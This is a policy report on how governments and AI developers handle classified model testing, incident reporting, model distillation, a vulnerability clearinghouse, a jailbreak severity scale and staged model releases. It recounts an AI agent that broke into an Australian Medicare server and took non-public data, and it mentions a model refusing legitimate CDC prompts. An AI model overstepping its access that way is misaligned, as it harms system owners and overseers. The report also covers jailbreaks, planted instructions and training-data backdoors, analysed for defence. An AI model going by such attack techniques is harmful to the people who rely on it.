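Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a type of industrial control system through a flaw that only the agency knows about. In an unclassified test, the developer's engineers could see the prompts and the model's answers and start on a repair immediately, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. In a classified test, only cleared engineers could read the prompts and answers, because they would reveal the flaw. Those engineers couldn't copy the evidence into the company's ordinary bug reports, use it as training data on its ordinary computers, or tell uncleared colleagues why a change was needed.

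The cleared engineers could ask their colleagues to block a general type of request, but colleagues who don't know the reason for the rule can easily make it too narrow. If the developer blocks everything about that type of control system to be safe, it also turns away the people who maintain such systems. Officials could instead prepare a version of the finding that they can share, as the NNSA did with its indicators, but this takes the time of experts who know both the secret and what a company needs. Either way, only the government can rerun the secret test to see whether the fix worked.

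In 2026 companies made sensitive discoveries of their own. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidance for companies, which people who run computer systems can follow without seeing the mathematics. The discoveries did not affect newer encryption standards, which cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers. The case was easier than most because these standards already existed, whereas there is no ready-made replacement for a model with a dangerous ability.

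### Clearances, rooms and computers

An engineer who wants to see classified results needs a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor their clearance application, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. Clearances are also normally open only to US citizens. Frontier developers recruit worldwide, so the person who designed a faulty safeguard may be ineligible to read the report about it.

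Eligible applicants wait months for a clearance. According to the latest averages from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days for employees of Pentagon contractors, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. An engineer who applied for Top Secret on April 1, 2026 and waited the average time would have received it on November 30. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer therefore can't wait for a classified finding before it starts getting people cleared.

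The whole process for a Top Secret clearance takes an average of 205 days, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, against an official target of 75. The *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a federal progress report, announced the fastest investigations in over a decade, with an average of 57 days for Top Secret, but the investigation is only part of the process. Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

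All these numbers are rough. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a job board's guide for employers, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20%. Even if the reported average wait for a Top Secret clearance were off by 20%, the wait would still be more than six months.

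Employees can face delays even after they are cleared. The government now monitors clearance holders continuously, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new programme. Employers complained to officials that there was no reliable timetable for resolving such cases.

Both the company and its staff need approval. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Staff also have to read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence in government-approved rooms where phones are not allowed. A developer can pay to build its own room or send its engineers to an agency's, which can mean a journey to read a few pages of test results.

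Computers are probably the hardest part to provide quickly. Classified networks do not connect to the public internet, and they run in physically separate data centres with stricter security. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report, said in May that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT because these needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were in short supply on classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on older chips, which was one reason the White House let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

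The White House approved a $9 billion request to buy chips for the spy agencies, but Congress still had to consent. The White House was also redirecting another $800 million to get some computing capacity sooner. The agencies want the chips mainly for intelligence work, so not all of this money counts as a cost of testing. Even with the money, they faced a significant delay while cloud companies built suitable data centres. Until then, they could do some work on unclassified networks, but what they typed might expose secrets.

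### When the developer can't see its own model

Agencies also use AI models for daily work on classified networks, where a developer may lose most of its usual means of control. On its public service, Anthropic can detect suspicious use and sometimes intervene while it is happening. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The court found that a monitor on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but that Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its contract bans certain uses, such as mass surveillance of Americans, but the company has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

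To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the new model before they approve it. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on both the public Claude and Claude Gov, Anthropic may be able to protect the public version within days while the classified version stays vulnerable for much longer.

This is less alarming than it would be on a public service, because the users have been vetted and some may do things that Anthropic forbids its other customers, such as offensive hacking. An insider could still misuse the model, but unnecessary refusals may be a more common problem. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with the agency and outside partners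 to solve it. On a classified network, Anthropic would depend entirely on users to report such refusals.

The arrangement benefits the government because nobody at the company can change the model during a military operation. The Pentagon cited the risk of such changes when it blacklisted Anthropic, but in court the government backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access.

OpenAI negotiated more control for itself. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only service with safeguards that OpenAI operates and classifiers that it can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI would therefore have a better chance than Anthropic of noticing and correcting misuse, although the public can't check how much its cleared staff see. It also has to keep enough cleared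 specialists on staff for as long as the service runs. OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

An agency that relies on a developer's service can lose access to it. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with its own copy of the weights no longer depends on a supplier's policies, finances or staff clearances.

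| | Service run by the developer (OpenAI's agreement) | Model supplied to the government (Claude Gov) | Open weights run by an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use | The government and, to some extent, cleared OpenAI staff | The government | The agency |
| Who updates the safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic, by training a new model that the government must approve | The agency |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes, by ending the service | Not once the government has deployed it | No |
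| Cleared developer staff | Needed throughout | Needed for support | Not needed |

Grogan is right about continuity, but an agency that uses an open-weight model has to build and maintain its own safeguards, and it needs people who understand the model well enough to repair it. A foreign intelligence service can also download the same weights and practise on them for months, until it finds a hidden instruction that reliably misleads the model. It could then plant that instruction in a document that it expects American analysts to intercept and feed to their copy. With a closed model, it would have to practise on a public version that may differ from the classified one, and the developer might notice the attempts. The agency may also have to accept a less capable model than the leading closed ones.

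The government has left open-weight models out of its new testing programme. The White House told major developers about the exclusion in August 2026, on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promoted American open-source AI at a security conference, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can still download and test these models after publication without permission. But the developer can't recall copies that others have already made, so a classified test would be most useful before the weights are published.

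## Sharing information on threats, flaws and incidents

A test covers one model and usually lasts a few weeks. Between tests, governments and developers each learn things the other could use. A developer may notice outsiders copying its model, while an intelligence service may know who they are. Whether this information arrives in time depends on who has to send it, where it goes and what the sender stands to lose.

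### From developer to government: the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

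OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

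OpenAI took about eight of the twelve weeks to notice the breach. It found it during a review of billions of agent runs, which began after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by August 12, but the company did not report it for at least another 29 days. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents.

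OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day and got to the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing from the start, but Services Australia did not ask it for details until September 22, Bot Mutiny reported, citing the Guardian.

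No Australian law seems to have set OpenAI a deadline for reporting the Medicare breach. The country's privacy law requires notice of serious leaks of personal information, and OpenAI had found no such leak. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to state emergency officials within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably didn't cover the breach. Even if it had, state officials would not necessarily have passed the report on to the Australian government. A 15-day limit starting at discovery would have shortened the total delay only from 84 days to about 70, because most of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach.

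On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), also covers the government's own procedures, including how agencies escalate an incident and tell one another about it. Those procedures needed attention because a reporting deadline does little good if nobody monitors the inbox that receives the reports.

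Penalties could backfire if they are heavier for having an incident than for failing to report it. OpenAI learned of the breach because it went looking, and a company that expects to be prosecuted for whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. The review recommends drawing up options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which carries this risk unless prompt reporting counts strongly in a company's favour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that companies may also hesitate to report harm because of their reputations. Governments have reputations to protect too, and the released messages show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

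OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such cases. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

### Company reports on copying, and what the government gave back

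Developers have been quicker to report wrongs done to them, such as the unauthorised distillation of their models. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it becomes contentious when a company distils a rival's model against the rival's terms of use. Securing the model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the copier needs only the model's answers.

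Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. According to Just Security, an online legal journal, Microsoft's researchers saw warning signs in 2024, when people allegedly connected to DeepSeek took large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

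Each company can see only its own traffic. Someone copying AI models who spreads requests across several developers, cloud providers and resellers may look to each of them like a handful of busy customers. A government can combine what the companies see and add its own intelligence. In April the White House said in a memo that it would share information about these copying campaigns with AI companies and help them coordinate, PC Gamer reported, citing the Financial Times.

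The public result was a joint advisory on September 8, about seven months after the developers' main disclosures. In it, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

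The agencies described how the copying works. Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They get around geographic restrictions through a grey market of relay services known as "transfer stations", and their software switches to another route when a frontier developer blocks one. To detect this, a frontier developer can look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, or single subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a whole company.

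The agencies advised developers to detect such patterns, to share information about them with one another and with cloud providers, and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training data. Altering answers may not always work, because the agencies say copiers already check the quality of what they collect to spot such tricks. It could also harm honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

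OpenAI and Anthropic must have known much of this already, since it happened on their own systems. They probably gained most from seeing what had happened at other companies. Smaller developers and resellers, which have fewer investigators, got a list of things to look for. The agencies placed no restrictions on who could share the document, which helped it spread, but they had to leave out anything that would expose a secret source.

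The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation in April "pure slander". It also said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

Independent observers mostly accept that the copying happened but disagree about how much it mattered. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said it partly explained China's rapid progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which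 cover seven Chinese labs, measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference, so the volume alone doesn't show how much the copying helped.

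The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The evidence for large-scale copying is strong, because several American companies reported it separately, but the agencies gave too little support for the claim that copying is the core of the accused companies' work.

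Governments can also share know-how without revealing secrets. CSET suggested that agencies share what they have learned from running secure facilities, even when they can't share intelligence about a particular spy. It also noted that a CISA programme had already run exercises in which participants talked through an AI-related cyber emergency.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models are finding flaws in other people's software, and someone has to report them to the people who can fix them. If every company and agency reports separately, the volunteers who maintain a popular program may receive several reports of the same flaw, as well as reports of flaws that don't exist.

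EO 14409 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The White House order gives it four jobs. It should:

- coordinate who scans which software, so that teams don't duplicate or disrupt one another's work
- find flaws and confirm that reported ones are real
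- decide which flaws need fixing first
- coordinate the repairs and get the patches to users.

Suppose AI agents at two companies find the same flaw in software that controls water pumps. The clearinghouse would merge the reports, have someone reproduce the flaw, and rank it above a more easily exploited flaw in a photo editor. It would then work with the software's maker on a patch and try to get it to water utilities quickly. Speed matters because, as Anthropic has noted, attackers can sometimes work out an attack from the patch. Once the first utility has the patch, the others are in more danger until they install it.

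The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the order's deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle could coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes. Anthropic was expected to join and had committed to giving officials advance access to threat intelligence.

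The missing data protection plan matters a great deal, because foreign hackers would want to steal a list of serious, unfixed flaws. The NSA's part in the project may also make companies hesitate, because the agency breaks into foreign networks and can use some flaws that remain secret. Companies may worry about liability too, because if they receive a warning and don't fix their software, customers who are attacked could use the warning against them in court.

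Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that, a month after the launch, experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled since.

On October 4 Trump announced another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The announcement did not mention CISA, and a month later the administration was still leaving it out of public discussion of the task force. Experts feared that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller,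 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Working with those operators is already a large part of CISA's job, and EO 14409 also gives it a place in the clearinghouse, so a water utility that learns of a flaw could reasonably be unsure whom to contact.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Security teams have long rated software flaws on a common scale, so a company that receives a "critical" report knows roughly how serious the flaw is. Jailbreaks had no such scale, so if a government tester reported breaking a model's safeguards in six hours, the developer could consider the result trivial while the government considered it an emergency.

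Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after the US government forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

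The rating depends on four scores. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give the factory password of a discontinued office printer, but answers if the user asks in rhyme. The password is in the printer's manual, which anyone can download, and the rhyme is on a public forum.

| Axis | What it measures | The printer rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available | Zero, because the manual is public |
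| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the same technique works on | Zero, because it works for one printer |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | High, because anyone can retype the rhyme |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Full marks, because it is already public |

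Normally a rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there, so the rhyme is rated CJS-0 even though anyone can find and use it. If the rhyme had also unlocked methods, unknown to experts, of breaking into current systems, it would have scored high on every axis.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Since the rating depends on what else is available, raters need to know what rival models and ordinary hacking tools can do.

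Raters may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule guards against a developer understating its own problems.

The draft adds the scores together, so a jailbreak that gives little help but is public and easy to use can score close to one that gives expert help but is hard to find, although the second could do much more damage. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but criminals may find it independently, and nobody would know to revise the rating. The draft also provides no way to settle disagreements between a developer and a government over a score, although a common scale would be most useful in those cases. It leaves out jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons, where the capability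 gain is harder to measure because nobody can safely test the answer.

If a developer and a government disagree about a total, they can still see which of the four scores they disagree about. Anthropic has asked for criticism, and outside researchers can send it possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws.

### Between rivals

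Developers also have reasons to warn one another directly. A customer whom one company bans for copying may open an account with a competitor the same day, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others.

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. CSET suggested that the Forum could also serve as a single point of contact for national security agencies, which would spare each company some work. xAI, a frontier developer whose Grok models the September advisory lists among those copied, was not one of the six members at the time.

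Trade secrets limit what members will share, because a company that explains how it caught someone copying its model also reveals how its monitoring works. Competition law also limits sharing, since rivals that exchange customer lists or jointly decide whom to refuse can look like a cartel. Describing an attack carries much less of that risk than naming a customer, but a company often needs the name, or at least the payment details and network addresses, to recognise someone a competitor has just banned.

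Some want a more formal body, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI like those that banks and electricity companies already have. Members send in reports, and analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and warn the other members. CSET described an AI centre as a more ambitious and comprehensive link between developers and national security agencies, an idea that a bipartisan group of senators had raised in 2024. The Trump administration also called for a centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, mainly to serve critical infrastructure.

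Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a centre set up through the Department of Homeland Security in which frontier developers and security agencies exchange threat intelligence. They worry mainly about attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for instance by planting text online for developers to train it on. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a hidden weakness, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A developer that found such documents could warn its rivals before they trained on the same material. The warning would do it little harm, because it would reveal something about the attacker and almost nothing about the developer's own model.

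CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, would be the natural host for the centre, but the White House is leaving CISA out of the White House task force. If the centre seemed cut off from the officials making the decisions, companies would have little reason to send it sensitive reports.

### The people who answer the messages

Developers and governments don't appear to publish what these channels cost, but keeping one person on duty at all times would cost roughly $1.2 million a year. Covering all 8,760 hours takes nearly five full-time employees working 1,800 hours each, and this estimate assumes each costs $250,000 a year with overheads. The total would be a very small expense for a frontier developer. Services Australia might have avoided most of its 36-hour delay by having its existing night staff watch the inbox.

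Investigating an incident costs far more than sharing the findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) and the blog's related coverage, OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than 500,000 a day, presumably in US dollars. The figure is second-hand and probably includes computing as well as staff. If it is right, a month of review costs about $15 million, as much as the desk would cost in 12 years. Anthropic also had to pay for a search of its records, though it told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

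Each new channel for sharing information adds work for developers and governments. An American developer whose agent breaks into a foreign hospital may need to tell the hospital, the foreign government, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CISA, the White House task force and perhaps a state regulator, each of which may want different details by a different date. Governments also need staff, but EO 14409 set aside no money for the clearinghouse, so the agencies must rely on existing funds.

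## Government review before release and early access for trusted partners

A clearinghouse can pass on a patch, but hospitals and water utilities still need time to install it. If a developer gives everyone access at once to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, criminals can start using it while those operators are still repairing their systems. Section 3 of EO 14409 tries to give them that time by staging the release of the most capable hacking models. The government examines the models first, then trusted partners get access, and then the public does. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process, weeks before officials finished writing the rules.

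### Why defenders go first

Suppose a model can find a flaw in a hospital's appointment software. An attacker only has to find the flaw and use it, but the hospital has to find it, wait for the software's maker to write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything and install it on every machine. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker will probably finish first. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes the same problem on a national scale, with advanced models exposing flaws faster than governments and infrastructure operators can respond.

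Anthropic staged a release before the order existed. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave a handful of partners access to its Mythos model, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Each company chose its own partners, often including major business customers. Anthropic also staged its next release by version. The Brennan Center (2026) explained that Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

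A developer has good reasons to give its customers early access first, because it knows who they are, has contracts with them and can watch how they use the model. But its biggest customers don't necessarily have the most dangerous security flaws, and a rural hospital is unlikely to be one of those customers. The hospital may still benefit if a partner makes the software it uses and fixes that software for everyone, but this doesn't help with systems the hospital set up itself.

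To reach these smaller organisations, the White House told CISA in Section 2 of the order to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Many of them would also need someone who knows how to use such a model.

The head start lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, three weeks after OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable in performance. It still trailed the leading closed American models in the British and American hacking tests, so the defenders probably kept some of their advantage. But a delay that applies only to American companies loses value quickly when foreign competitors are this close.

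### The steps in the order

The process begins when a developer asks officials whether a model it is still building would count as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides based on the classified hacking tests. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the review.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, considers the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. AI models are probabilistic, so the same model can fail a hacking task on one attempt and succeed on the next. It may also do better with more time or different tools. Whether it passes the threshold depends partly on how the NSA runs the test, and a result for an unfinished model may be out of date by launch.

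The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to trusted partners. If that release were planned for September 1, the developer could give the government access on August 2. The order sets no date for general release, so the public might get the model on September 2 or several months later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that press accounts had wrongly described a 30-day review before *public* release. The article also cited reports that the original plan was for 90 days and that the cut to 30 was critical for winning over a sceptical industry. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

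Under the order, officials' access to a developer's model must come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. In practice, officials would have to protect the model from hackers and from their own staff, use it only for agreed purposes, and avoid sharing what they learn with the developer's competitors. The order leaves the details to a separate framework. Developers can't enforce the order in court, so a company that wants a remedy for a leak would probably need a contract.

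The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long early access may last. Just Security noted that a model could in principle stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of being selected. That is sensible advice for any one company, but it favours those that can afford to lobby in Washington.

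The section's final clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause covers only what officials do under section 3, so it doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws.

### The GPT-5.6 release

The first test of the order came 23 days after President Trump signed it. On June 25, 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

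OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Before the preview, OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations got access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its own strongest cybersecurity model.

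OpenAI objected to making government control over access "the long-term default", according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The government process it was following had no agreed rules. At a briefing that day, its executives said the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

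Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch of the model. OpenAI released it to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

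A delay of this kind can give defenders a head start or give the developer time to improve its safeguards. OpenAI did not name the 20 organisations or say what kind they were, so outsiders can't tell whether those with early access maintain important software. The changes Altman mentioned suggest that OpenAI also used the two weeks to work on the product itself. If officials were mainly concerned about better safeguards, giving selected companies early access did little to address that concern, and further testing would have mattered more.

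### The framework nobody may read

The White House declared the voluntary framework finished on August 3. It was supposed to explain how a developer asks for a decision, how the government protects a model and which partners get early access. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

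The press has reported a few of its terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to continue A/B testing without government interference during development. In A/B testing, a developer gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results. The White House accepted the companies' request, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited Politico.

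Consulting the three companies made sense because they were bound to understand the industry's technical problems better than officials did. But they also helped shape rules that their smaller competitors couldn't see. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that doesn't know the rules can't plan a launch around them, as its informed rivals can, and may learn of a problem only when its model is ready.

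The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that it had blacked out nearly all the useful parts. On October 30 the government refused to release another 60 pages, including the framework itself, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

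The government had to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through it:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
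- 28 messages to AI developers, totalling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that treated the document as unclassified. Some secrecy about the 28 messages is easier to defend, because the government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This also suggests that officials were choosing among organisations that already did business with the developers. If so, the government's list, like the companies' own programmes, could have few places for a small utility that has never bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic.

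### How officials handled later releases

The messages also show that the practice extended beyond GPT-5.6. They run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to September 17, ten weeks after the model's general release. Five days after the last message, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some of the September messages may have been about those models, but the list doesn't mention them. The list also doesn't show that the practice stopped on September 17, because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request two days earlier.

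Companies wanted to be on the list, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Getting a new model weeks before competitors lets a business repair its systems sooner, but it also lets the business learn to use the model in its products sooner. As early access becomes more valuable for ordinary business, more applicants will have reasons to join that are unrelated to security.

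In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had practical importance because the national cyber director's office had asked developers in September to let American agencies test new models before the British institute did. In December VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that officials were by then doing more than choosing partners. The report didn't name the models, so outsiders can't compare those decisions with the treatment of GPT-5.6.

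### Voluntary review or licensing

The White House denies that it licenses AI models. In July an official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that companies take part voluntarily and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is accurate on paper, since the order doesn't require any developer to submit a model and sets no penalty for refusing. In October the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

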